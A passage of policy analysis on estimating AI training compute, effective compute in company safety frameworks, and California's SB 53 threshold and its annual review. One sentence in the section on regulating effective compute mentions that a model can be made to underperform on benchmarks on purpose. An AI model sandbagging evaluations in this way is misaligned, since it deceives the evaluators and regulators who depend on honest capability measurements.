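This much error is tolerable when estimating trends. Epoch AI found that adding the 11 imputed models did not noticeably change the results of its study, which fitted lines through 49 Chinese models and 60 others. But researchers also reuse individual figures. Kumar and Manning treated GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest training run of 2024 and scaled their model for that year to match. That figure came from Epoch's database and was probably imputed.

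### A worked example at 10^26

An emulator might estimate a model's training compute at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log10, when the threshold is 10^26. The log10 of the estimate is 26.30, so the threshold is 0.30, or one standard deviation, below it. If the error is normally distributed, the chance that the true value is under the threshold is about 16 percent, and most people would conclude that the model is over it.

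Suppose that algorithmic efficiency has tripled since developers trained the calibration models. The new model then needed only a third as much compute to reach its score, so the corrected estimate is 6.7 × 10^25, with a log10 of 25.82. The score and the curve are unchanged, but the threshold is now 0.18 above the estimate on the log10 scale, or 0.59 standard deviations, and the chance that the true value is below the threshold is about 72 percent.

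The chance is 50 percent if the efficiency gain was twofold and 91 percent if it was fivefold. An analyst would learn more by determining the efficiency gain than by halving the noise in the scores.

A standard deviation of 0.3 is also generous, since it matches Epoch's Confident grade, but Epoch gives estimates based on similar capabilities as an example of its Speculative grade.

| Standard deviation in log10 | Chance of being under 10^26, no efficiency gain | Chance of being under 10^26, threefold gain |
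| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 16% | 72% |
| 0.61 | 31% | 61% |
| 0.91 | 37% | 58% |

Both figures move towards 50 percent as uncertainty increases. At the Speculative level, an estimate of twice the threshold is weak evidence of which side of the threshold the model is on, whether or not the analyst corrects for efficiency.

Epoch addresses drift by restricting the calibration set. When it estimated the training compute of leading language models from 2024, it fitted the curve only to models roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more efficient. This leaves fewer models to fit, and it works only if the analyst can tell how efficient the unknown model is. That efficiency depends on the training compute the analyst is trying to estimate.

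### Beyond the data and near the ceiling

The curve relating benchmark scores to training compute can only be calibrated on models whose developers publish training details, and those developers have seldom trained the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is among the largest models with enough published detail to calculate training compute directly. An estimate of 2 × 10^26 FLOP is about five times higher, in a range where there may be no models to calibrate the curve.

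Misjudging a benchmark's maximum score distorts compute estimates more for models that score near that maximum. Suppose 5 percent of a benchmark's questions have wrong answers in the key, so a perfect model would score 95 percent, but an analyst unaware of this fits a curve that rises to 100. The analyst's curve can match the correct one in height and slope at 50 percent, where the calibration models score. At 71 percent, the estimates are still close, at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP from the analyst's curve and 2.3 × 10^26 from the correct one. At 90 percent, the analyst's estimate is too low by a factor of about 4.5.

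Even with a perfect answer key, scores near 100 percent are a poor guide to compute. On the curve in the example, a rise from 50 to 52 percent corresponds to 1.3 times the compute, while a rise from 95 to 97 percent corresponds to six times. The curve gives no finite estimate for a model that answers every question correctly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes the same S-shaped relationship between benchmark scores and general capability, in which a benchmark distinguishes well only between models whose capability is close to its difficulty.

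A benchmark hard enough for the newest models may leave hardly any calibration models with useful scores. Denain found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did no better on GPQA Diamond than random guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the format of the questions. Such scores are almost useless for estimating how the curve should rise.

Epoch AI gets around this problem for its capability scale by combining results from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, using models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one to connect the two. This assumes that a single number can represent a model's ability, which Epoch calls an over-simplification. The scale also doesn't convert capability into compute, which is the harder half of the problem.

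### Models that do better than their training compute suggests

Distillation can make an emulator overestimate a model's training compute. An essay by Epoch AI, written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, gives DistilBERT as an early example. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, the language model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute. An emulator calibrated on models trained without distillation would estimate nearly the same compute for DistilBERT as for BERT, which is about 30 times too much.

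Under the Commission's rules, the larger model's training does not count towards the student's total, so counting it is plainly a legal error. To avoid this error, an analyst has to find out whether the model was distilled, which outsiders usually learn only if the developer tells them. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". That statement, along with his remark that training cost "a few $10M's", makes Epoch's benchmark-based estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP easier to believe.

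Estimates of training compute from benchmark scores have larger errors for reasoning models, because part of these models' performance comes from working through problems at length during use. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, while o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77 percent. Epoch thinks the extra training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

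If each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, a gain of 29 points corresponds to about 260 times the compute. Applied to GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that would put o1-high at about 10^28 FLOP. This is 20 times the compute of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP was still the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list in September 2026. The slope is an average over many models and shouldn't be extrapolated this far, but the error would still be large after any reasonable adjustment.

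Recalibrating on reasoning models would remove only some of the error, because the user can often choose how long the model thinks. Claude Opus 4.6 has four levels of reasoning effort, so it can have four scores on the same benchmark, and the emulator would turn them into four different compute estimates for the same training run. Tools can also raise scores. Epoch AI shows OpenAI's o3 scoring well above its usual level when it can use them. An analyst should at least compare scores obtained without tools and at similar effort, but developers tend to advertise the best result.

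Compute estimates based on benchmark scores can also be too low. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. An emulator fitted to those models would underestimate Grok 4's training compute. A model that gained little from a very large training run could therefore exceed a legal threshold without scoring high enough to be identified.

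Even a perfect emulator of Epoch AI's figures would leave out one kind of compute that the European Commission counts toward its 10^25 threshold. Epoch adds up pre-training and post-training but excludes the generation of synthetic data, which the Commission includes if the data is not public. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch calls an extreme case, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

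### McCandlish's statement about the Claude models of 2026

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP and that people overestimate the figure. His claim is unverified, and he neither gave totals for individual models nor explained what he was counting.

His claim would be a good test of the emulator if outsiders had published estimates for the same models. Epoch AI has estimates for several earlier ones:

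| Model | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Main basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Reported training cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier Claude models |

Opus 4, from May 2025, is the only one of these models with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch grades that estimate Speculative. Epoch reasoned that Opus 4 is larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and so probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a range that includes the 10^26 threshold. The range also depends partly on the figure for 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch had imputed from benchmark scores.

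There is no known published estimate of training compute for a Claude model released in 2026, but some people have estimated the models' size. The *Special edition* (2026) of the newsletter The Memo estimates the size of Opus 4.6 from its price, chip supply and user demand. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a blog post that its author labels as speculative, mentions another method, inferring the number of parameters from how many obscure facts a model can state correctly. Either method would give only the number of parameters, and the design formula also requires the number of training tokens.

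McCandlish's claim therefore tests the general belief that leading models are now well past 10^26, not any particular estimate. That belief has a reasonable basis. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Applying that rate to a figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Opus 4 gives about 7.5 × 10^26 a year later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

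These projections cover the whole industry, so Anthropic could have stayed mostly below the line without making them wrong. A newer model can also use less compute than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI got better returns at the time from scaling up post-training than from a larger pre-training run. If Anthropic made a similar choice in 2026, extrapolating the old trend would produce the overestimates that McCandlish describes. This evidence makes his claim plausible but doesn't confirm it.

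It is also less informative than it sounds. Developers sell models in several sizes, and "most" could be true if all the small ones were under 10^26 FLOP and the largest were far above it. The models may not be separate cases either. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tests models on dated events and suggests that every Claude model from Opus 4.7 onwards may come from one pre-training run, because their knowledge fades at about the same date. If so, a single run of less than 10^26 FLOP could account for much of the year's list.

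Not knowing the accounting method matters most for a model near the threshold. Suppose pre-training took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning took another 2 × 10^25. The model is under 10^26 if McCandlish counted only pre-training and over it if he counted both. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, so by 2026 the later stages could have been a large part of the total.

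Unlike outside analysts, McCandlish is in a position to know the real figures. But his employer has an interest in the rules, which apply to its own models, and it wants the threshold lowered. A claim that strong models need less than 10^26 FLOP supports the case for lowering it. In Europe the claim would make little difference, because a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is still at nine times the threshold there.

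Anthropic has made this kind of statement before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reproduced a note from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. After Mollick published an article, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch's estimate for that model relies on Anthropic's comments about its cost, so the estimate cannot independently confirm what Anthropic said. The same would be true of any estimate for the 2026 models that used McCandlish's statement as evidence.

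## Effective compute in company safety policies

Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores become inaccurate when algorithmic efficiency improves. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for that improvement, that is, the compute developers would have needed to reach a model's performance with the methods of some earlier date. The model in the earlier example took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train but performed like older models trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so its effective compute relative to the older methods is 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

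In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote effective compute into a voluntary safety policy. They needed a signal for when to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Thorough tests are slow and often require extra training, so a company cannot run them continuously. It can track effective compute more easily, while the main training run is under way.

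### Estimating a training run that never happened

Chips can log the operations they perform, but effective compute refers to a training run that nobody carried out, the one with the old methods. A developer has to estimate it from a scaling trend fitted to earlier models. A common form is

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, and a and b are constants that come from the fit. The developer measures the new model's loss and works out how much compute the old trend would need to reach it. The increase in effective compute over a baseline model is

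K = ((L0 − E) / (L1 − E))^(1/b)

where L0 is the baseline model's loss and L1 the new model's.

Suppose the baseline took 10^25 FLOP to train and reached a loss of 2.00, with E at 1.70 and b at 0.15. The developer trains a new model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and measures a loss of 1.94. K is then (0.30 / 0.24)^(1/0.15), or about 4.4. Raw compute has doubled, so better methods account for the remaining factor of 2.2.

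If the measured loss were 1.95 instead of 1.94, K would be 3.4. A policy that calls for testing at a fourfold increase would therefore apply at a loss of 1.94 but not at 1.95, although the two measurements differ by only half a percent.

Heim and Koessler call effective compute a relative metric because it depends on the reference model and performance measure that the developer picks. Two teams using different test data can get values of 3 and 5 for the same model and both be right. Raw training compute, by contrast, has a true value that the developer could know, even if an outsider has to infer it from scores. The validity of an effective compute measurement therefore means little until a rule fixes the baseline, the test data and the fitted curve.

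### Steps of four, two and six

Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train a model "if no improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques are included". In practice, it would measure this by tracking how capabilities scale, for example through loss on a test set.

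Anthropic built in a safety buffer by designing its warning tests to trigger at a capability level about a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. A model that just missed triggering them could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next round, which would leave a margin of 1.5 times to cover the time that testing takes. That margin also has to cover errors in the estimate. If the trend missed part of a model's progress, so that a measured fourfold increase raised dangerous abilities as much as a sixfold increase was expected to, the model would already be at the level of concern when the next tests began.

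OpenAI chose a smaller step. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company planned to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after "a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". It did not define effective compute. The separate mention of breakthroughs is odd, because effective compute should already include them. Perhaps OpenAI doubted that its scaling trends would reflect a breakthrough quickly, or used the term more narrowly than Anthropic did.

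Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set the largest increase in effective compute between tests. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A footnote defines effective compute as a measure of performance that "uses scaling laws to integrate model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress, and compute". Google estimated very roughly that a sixfold increase would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

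That estimate agrees with the design formula for training compute. If a developer increases parameters and training data in the same proportion, compute grows with the square of model size, so a sixfold increase in compute corresponds to a model about 2.45 times larger. If better algorithms supply a factor of 1.5 of that increase, raw compute has to grow only fourfold and model size twofold.

Google wanted its early warning tests to trigger before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous capability level. This minimum buffer was the same size as Google's testing interval, whereas Anthropic's buffer was 1.5 times its interval. Google also described its testing interval as an aim, while Anthropic had committed to its own.

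Comparing one company's effective compute step with another's requires knowing both companies' baselines and test data. Anthropic's fourfold step and Google's sixfold step refer to different curves, so the same model could count as a fourfold advance on Anthropic's curve and a sixfold advance on Google's.

### What the later policies kept

By April 2026, OpenAI and Google had moved to testing rules based on releases and changes in capability:

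| Policy | When the company tests |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | As often as needed, including after more than a twofold increase |
| Google, May 2024 | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements |
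| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before releases or changes that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability level |
| Google, April 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first external release, then after material changes in capability |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold step but moved it to a preliminary assessment, in which staff would determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model would qualify if it showed a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in areas relevant to risk, or if six months of progress in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Anthropic had found that a three-month cycle led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones.

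Anthropic also changed its definition of effective compute in 2024. Under the new definition, a K-fold increase meant that a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks had improved as much as if Anthropic had multiplied the baseline model's training compute by K. The 2023 definition had included better fine-tuning, but in 2024 Anthropic left fine-tuning to the six-month rule because it had no metric that could estimate its effect more precisely. A model with a new fine-tuning method could therefore have higher effective compute under the 2023 definition than under the 2024 one, even though both versions of the policy used the same term and the same factor of four.

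Anthropic planned to measure the increase in effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science. The weights can decide whether the increase reaches the step. Suppose a model shows a sixfold gain on code and a twofold gain on science, and the staff average the gains on a logarithmic scale. With equal weights the average is 3.5, which is below the step. If code gets two thirds of the weight, the average is 4.2, which is above it. Anthropic called the choice of method an open research question and warned that it might replace effective compute with another metric.

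Anthropic also used effective compute where an error would matter more. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another model with at least as much effective compute. One of its capability thresholds was AI that could cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress in a single year would multiply it by more than 1,000.

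In a forum discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic objected that the company promised only to make preliminary assessments "routinely", and argued for a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update did not accept the objection. The critic still had a point, because a fourfold increase in effective compute doesn't trigger testing until someone calculates it.

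Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* again in February 2026. The policy now provides for Risk Reports, which the company publishes online and aims to submit to independent reviewers. Anthropic expects to redact sensitive details about its training methods, which an outsider would need, among other things, to check an estimate of effective compute. The threshold for AI research still depended on whether AI doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified that wording in April after readers found it unclear.

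In April 2025, OpenAI stopped requiring tests at each twofold increase in effective compute. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead requires tests of every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any agent (including one for internal use) that substantially advances the frontier, and existing models when OpenAI significantly changes how people can use them. Smaller updates and distilled models qualify if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. OpenAI can also test a model during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

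OpenAI does not mention the twofold step in the change log, but it writes elsewhere in the document that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which lets it release better models more often. A signal from pre-training would miss many of those gains, so OpenAI probably dropped effective compute because the scaling trend no longer covered an important source of progress.

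OpenAI still counts raw compute where the law requires it. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU AI Act, the company's obligations for these models depend on legal compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), after a new frontier model's first release, the company checks whether later versions have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, rather than whether effective compute has grown by a set factor. Its staff consider factors such as a version's origin, size and benchmark results, and can run a lighter set of warning tests. Google kept the safety buffer and may test more often if progress becomes too fast for that buffer. These rules leave more to judgement than a rule based on a sixfold increase in effective compute, but they can account for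 improvements that do not show up in pre-training.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

Converting raw compute into effective compute without testing each model requires a general rate of efficiency gain. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of 20.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. The 95 percent interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The researchers fitted a scaling law with an added term for the year to more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, all on standard tests of how well a model predicts text.

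In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. It combined benchmark results into a single capability scale and compared how much training compute models from different dates needed to reach the same level. This method captures gains from later training that a text-prediction test would miss, but it is also affected by weaknesses in the benchmarks and compute estimates, which helps explain the wide range.

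Also in December 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated that once a model has reached a given level of capability, the compute needed to reach that level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This is called catch-up progress. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know that the level is attainable, can read about the methods, and may be able to train on the leading model's outputs.

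Anthropic's figure of 35-fold growth a year, which the company described as rough, includes growth in raw compute of about four- to fivefold a year. Dividing by that leaves an efficiency gain of about seven- to ninefold a year, close to Epoch's central estimate.

Small differences in the annual rate become large over the life of a law. The multiplier after 18 months is the annual rate raised to the power of 1.5:

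| Efficiency gain per year | Multiplier after 18 months | Compute that would then match an older 10^26 run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (Ho and colleagues) | 5 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 6 (Epoch AI) | 15 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 16 (MIRI researcher, low) | 64 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 60 (MIRI researcher, high) | 465 | 2.2 × 10^23 |

If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a developer could match the older model after 18 months with a new model that still exceeded the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. At sixfold a year, the new model would fall below that threshold. At 60-fold, it would need only about twice the compute at which the European Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

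Catch-up progress is the more relevant rate for a fixed legal threshold, because the threshold loses construct validity when models below it gain the abilities it was meant to catch. But 60-fold a year is the least certain figure in the table, and extending it over several years would be rash. Part of catch-up progress comes from copying a larger model that someone has already trained, and that model may well have been above the threshold.

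The rates also show how often the companies' triggers would have applied. Raw compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold. At that rate, leading models would on average pass a twofold step every 3.3 months, a fourfold step every 6.7 months and a sixfold step every 8.7 months. Under the early Anthropic and Google policies, the three-month rule would usually have come first, so the compute step mattered mainly for an unusually large jump from one model to the next.

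### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

All these annual rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that this proportion varies with scale. Earlier work implied that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and added estimates from the literature for others, but could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

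Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that much of the missing gain came from the switch to transformers, the design behind current language models. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read text one piece at a time. Transformers can relate all the pieces to each other at once. A transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage is larger in larger runs. With this effect included, the researchers could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. The gains from many of the other innovations they tested depended little on scale.

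If reducible loss falls as C^(−p) with the old method and as C^(−q) with the new one, the efficiency multiplier grows in proportion to C^(q/p − 1). For example, if q is 1.2 times p and the methods perform equally well at 10^18 FLOP, the multiplier is 4 at 10^21 FLOP, 10 at 10^23 and 40 at 10^26.

No single multiplier could convert every developer's raw compute fairly, because the efficiency gain depends on the scale of the training run. A developer that measured the gain in experiments at 10^21 FLOP and applied it to a run of 10^26 FLOP would understate effective compute tenfold. If a regulator applied the largest models' multiplier of 40 to a model trained with 10^21 FLOP, it would overstate effective compute by the same factor. An annual rate of threefold or sixfold is therefore an average for a particular range of sizes, and efficiency for small models may have improved much more slowly.

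This also weakens the assumption in catch-up estimates that compute requirements fall at a steady pace. A method that works best in very large runs helps the companies with the most chips but does little to help a small developer match last year's leading model.

### The case for effective compute, and the case against putting it in law

Effective compute is attractive because it tracks capability. If two developers reach the same performance, one with more chips and the other with better methods, their raw compute differs but their effective compute can be the same. A raw compute threshold would treat them differently, although a dangerous ability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to train. Effective compute also rises smoothly during training if the developer bases it on loss, which gives staff time to prepare tests and safeguards.

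Heim and Koessler suggest that a standard version of effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, perhaps based on an agreed basket of benchmarks. For now, they think effective compute suits companies' internal use, such as choosing when to test a model. In 2024 they recommended that regulators not use it.

Some of Heim and Koessler's reasons concern the choice of performance measure. Loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly, but it may be a poor indicator of what a model can do. If so, effective compute based on loss is hardly a better guide to risk than raw compute, and its name obscures this. Benchmarks are closer to real abilities, but scores can jump, and a developer can choose convenient tests or make its model underperform on purpose. With either measure, they warn, a number that seems to combine compute with capability may look like a complete measure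 of risk and discourage people from assessing the risk itself.

A model's effective compute also depends on when the developer measures it. Fine-tuning or better prompting can add a lot of effective compute while using very little actual compute, so the same model may have a much higher value at release than after pre-training. A rule would have to specify when to measure and which prompting methods count.

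Another reason is that before training, a developer can only forecast the performance that effective compute depends on, and Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable. To check effective compute after training, a regulator may need more confidential information than for raw compute, and expertise it may not have. Publishing effective compute next to raw compute would also let competitors calculate how efficient the developer's methods are.

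These objections have held up. Anthropic, with full access to its own models, still considered the right method an open question when it revised its policy in October 2024, and OpenAI later dropped its effective-compute step. A company that misjudges effective compute may test a model too early or too late, and can correct its method afterwards. Under a law, the same error would determine whether a developer had complied, and the developer would have supplied the baseline and the curve used for the estimate.

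A legislature could instead keep raw compute as the measure and lower the threshold as efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as only an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall. If defences against misuse improve, or society gets better at coping with a given ability, a model with that ability poses less risk. The threshold could then fall more slowly than efficiency improves, stay where it is or rise.

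## California's 10^26 line and its review in 2026

California's legislators kept raw training compute as their measure in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad dataset, produces general output and adapts to many tasks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and build an emergency shutdown mechanism.

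The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model released at 8 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a frontier model if its developer later uses more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP for further training. Integer operations also count, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic, as it might under a literal reading of the EU AI Act.

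A company is a frontier developer if it has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP. This definition seems to exclude companies that adapt someone else's model with less compute than that. Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The result is a frontier model, because the count includes the original run, but the company itself has not used 10^26 FLOP. In Europe it would become the provider of a new model after using a third of the original's compute, or about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, while in California it could apparently use up to 10^26 before becoming a frontier developer.

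The same wording allows a frontier model to exist without a frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26 but neither company's share does.

### Gaps in the counting rule

California's law has one sentence on what compute to include, whereas the European Commission wrote an annex on how to count it. The California law gives no formula, list of exclusions or margin of error, and it does not define an operation. The Commission counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, but chips usually perform both in one combined step. A developer that counted this step as one operation would halve its total, turning 1.8 × 10^26 into 9 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. A court would probably reject that count because the industry convention is two, but the law's text does not rule it out.

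It is harder to say whether the compute spent writing answers during reinforcement learning counts. Suppose pre-training took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the reinforcement learning training steps took 10^25. At the earlier example's ratio of 200 operations of writing for every 60 of training, writing the answers would take another 3.3 × 10^25. The total is 9 × 10^25 without the writing and about 1.23 × 10^26 with it. Including it seems the better reading, since SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning and requires courts to interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes.

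California's treatment of synthetic data is less clear, because its list of included activities does not mention it. A developer that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private text for pre-training must include that compute in its European total. In California, it could argue that this work came before the original training run and so does not count. It could make the same argument about the compute behind a larger model whose outputs it used for distillation.

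SB 53 has no rule for errors in compute estimates, so its threshold applies to the compute a developer actually used. This is stricter than in Europe, where a provider's duty to notify depends on its own estimate, provided the estimate is reasonable. If a developer in California honestly estimates 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure is 1.1 × 10^26, it has trained a frontier model and must meet the duties that follow. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's safety framework, but not mistakes about which models fall under the law.

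The state would struggle to discover the mistake. When a frontier developer releases a frontier model, it must publish seven basic facts about it, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, but not the training compute. A developer that concludes its model is under the line does not have to tell anyone, keep its calculation or explain its method. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and would need evidence of the model's total training compute to show that the law applied.

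An employee could supply that evidence, but SB 53's whistleblower section protects only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster may not qualify and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Cloud companies can often see how much chip time a customer used, but SB 53 gives them no role. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that SB 1047 would have placed duties on compute providers, while SB 53 regulates only model developers.

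### The revenue test

Most of SB 53's demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty or penalty | Who is subject to it |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger | All frontier developers |
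| Refrain from punishing protected whistleblowers | All frontier developers |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers |

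According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, an Assembly committee added the revenue test to spare smaller start-ups. The committee set it at $100 million, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. The compute threshold already excludes most start-ups, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs about $70 million even at a low rental rate. The revenue test therefore mainly helps companies that can pay for a very large training run but do not yet have much revenue.

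Accountants measure revenue every year by settled rules, so the revenue half of the definition has few of the compute half's problems. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing is not "large" in California, however much compute it uses. The definition also takes effect with a delay, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large developer in 2027.

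### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take much the same approach as California's law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act also uses a 10^26 threshold, but it gives developers less time to report an incident (72 hours, according to CSIS) and lacks California's whistleblower protections.

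Because New York's law is similar, it is harder for California to change its threshold alone. If California lowered it to 10^25 and New York did not, a developer with a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to publish a transparency report for it under California's law but not New York's. A large company could manage this, probably by applying the stricter rule everywhere. Differences in how the states count compute would be more awkward, because the same model could have a different correct total in each state.

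### The yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The recommendations go to the Legislature, which has to pass a new law to change the threshold, whereas the European Commission can change its own threshold by delegated act.

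The California Legislature told the department that the definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and consider thresholds used elsewhere. It must align the definition with a federal one if one exists and suits the law's purposes. It should also prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that let a developer know before training whether the law will cover it, and that someone other than the developer can verify.

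Those preferences favour raw compute over benchmark scores and effective compute, which are harder to predict and check. Verification is still raw compute's weakest point, because the state relies on the developer's own figure and does not ask to see it. The department could recommend fixing this without changing the threshold, for example by requiring developers to report their total compute and how they calculated it.

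The preferences are also hard to reconcile with the advice that Newsom had commissioned before the bill passed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came from a working group of academics and other experts, and legislators cited its principles with approval in SB 53. According to Mondaq's summary, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the working group wanted thresholds that the state could update and that combined compute with other factors, such as benchmark performance and the number of commercial users. But a developer learns its number of users only after release, when most of the duties in SB 53 have already begun. Such factors could bring more models under the law later, as the European Commission can by designation, but they could not replace a test that works before training.

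*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), treats the choice of which companies to regulate as still open and lists it among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims and collects evidence for future laws. On that view, when a model falls below the line, the state loses information as well as control, because nobody has to report what the model can do or what went wrong with it.

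Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, one of the report's advisers works at OpenAI, and another contributor works at the state office that receives incident reports.

### The November report and the incidents outside the law

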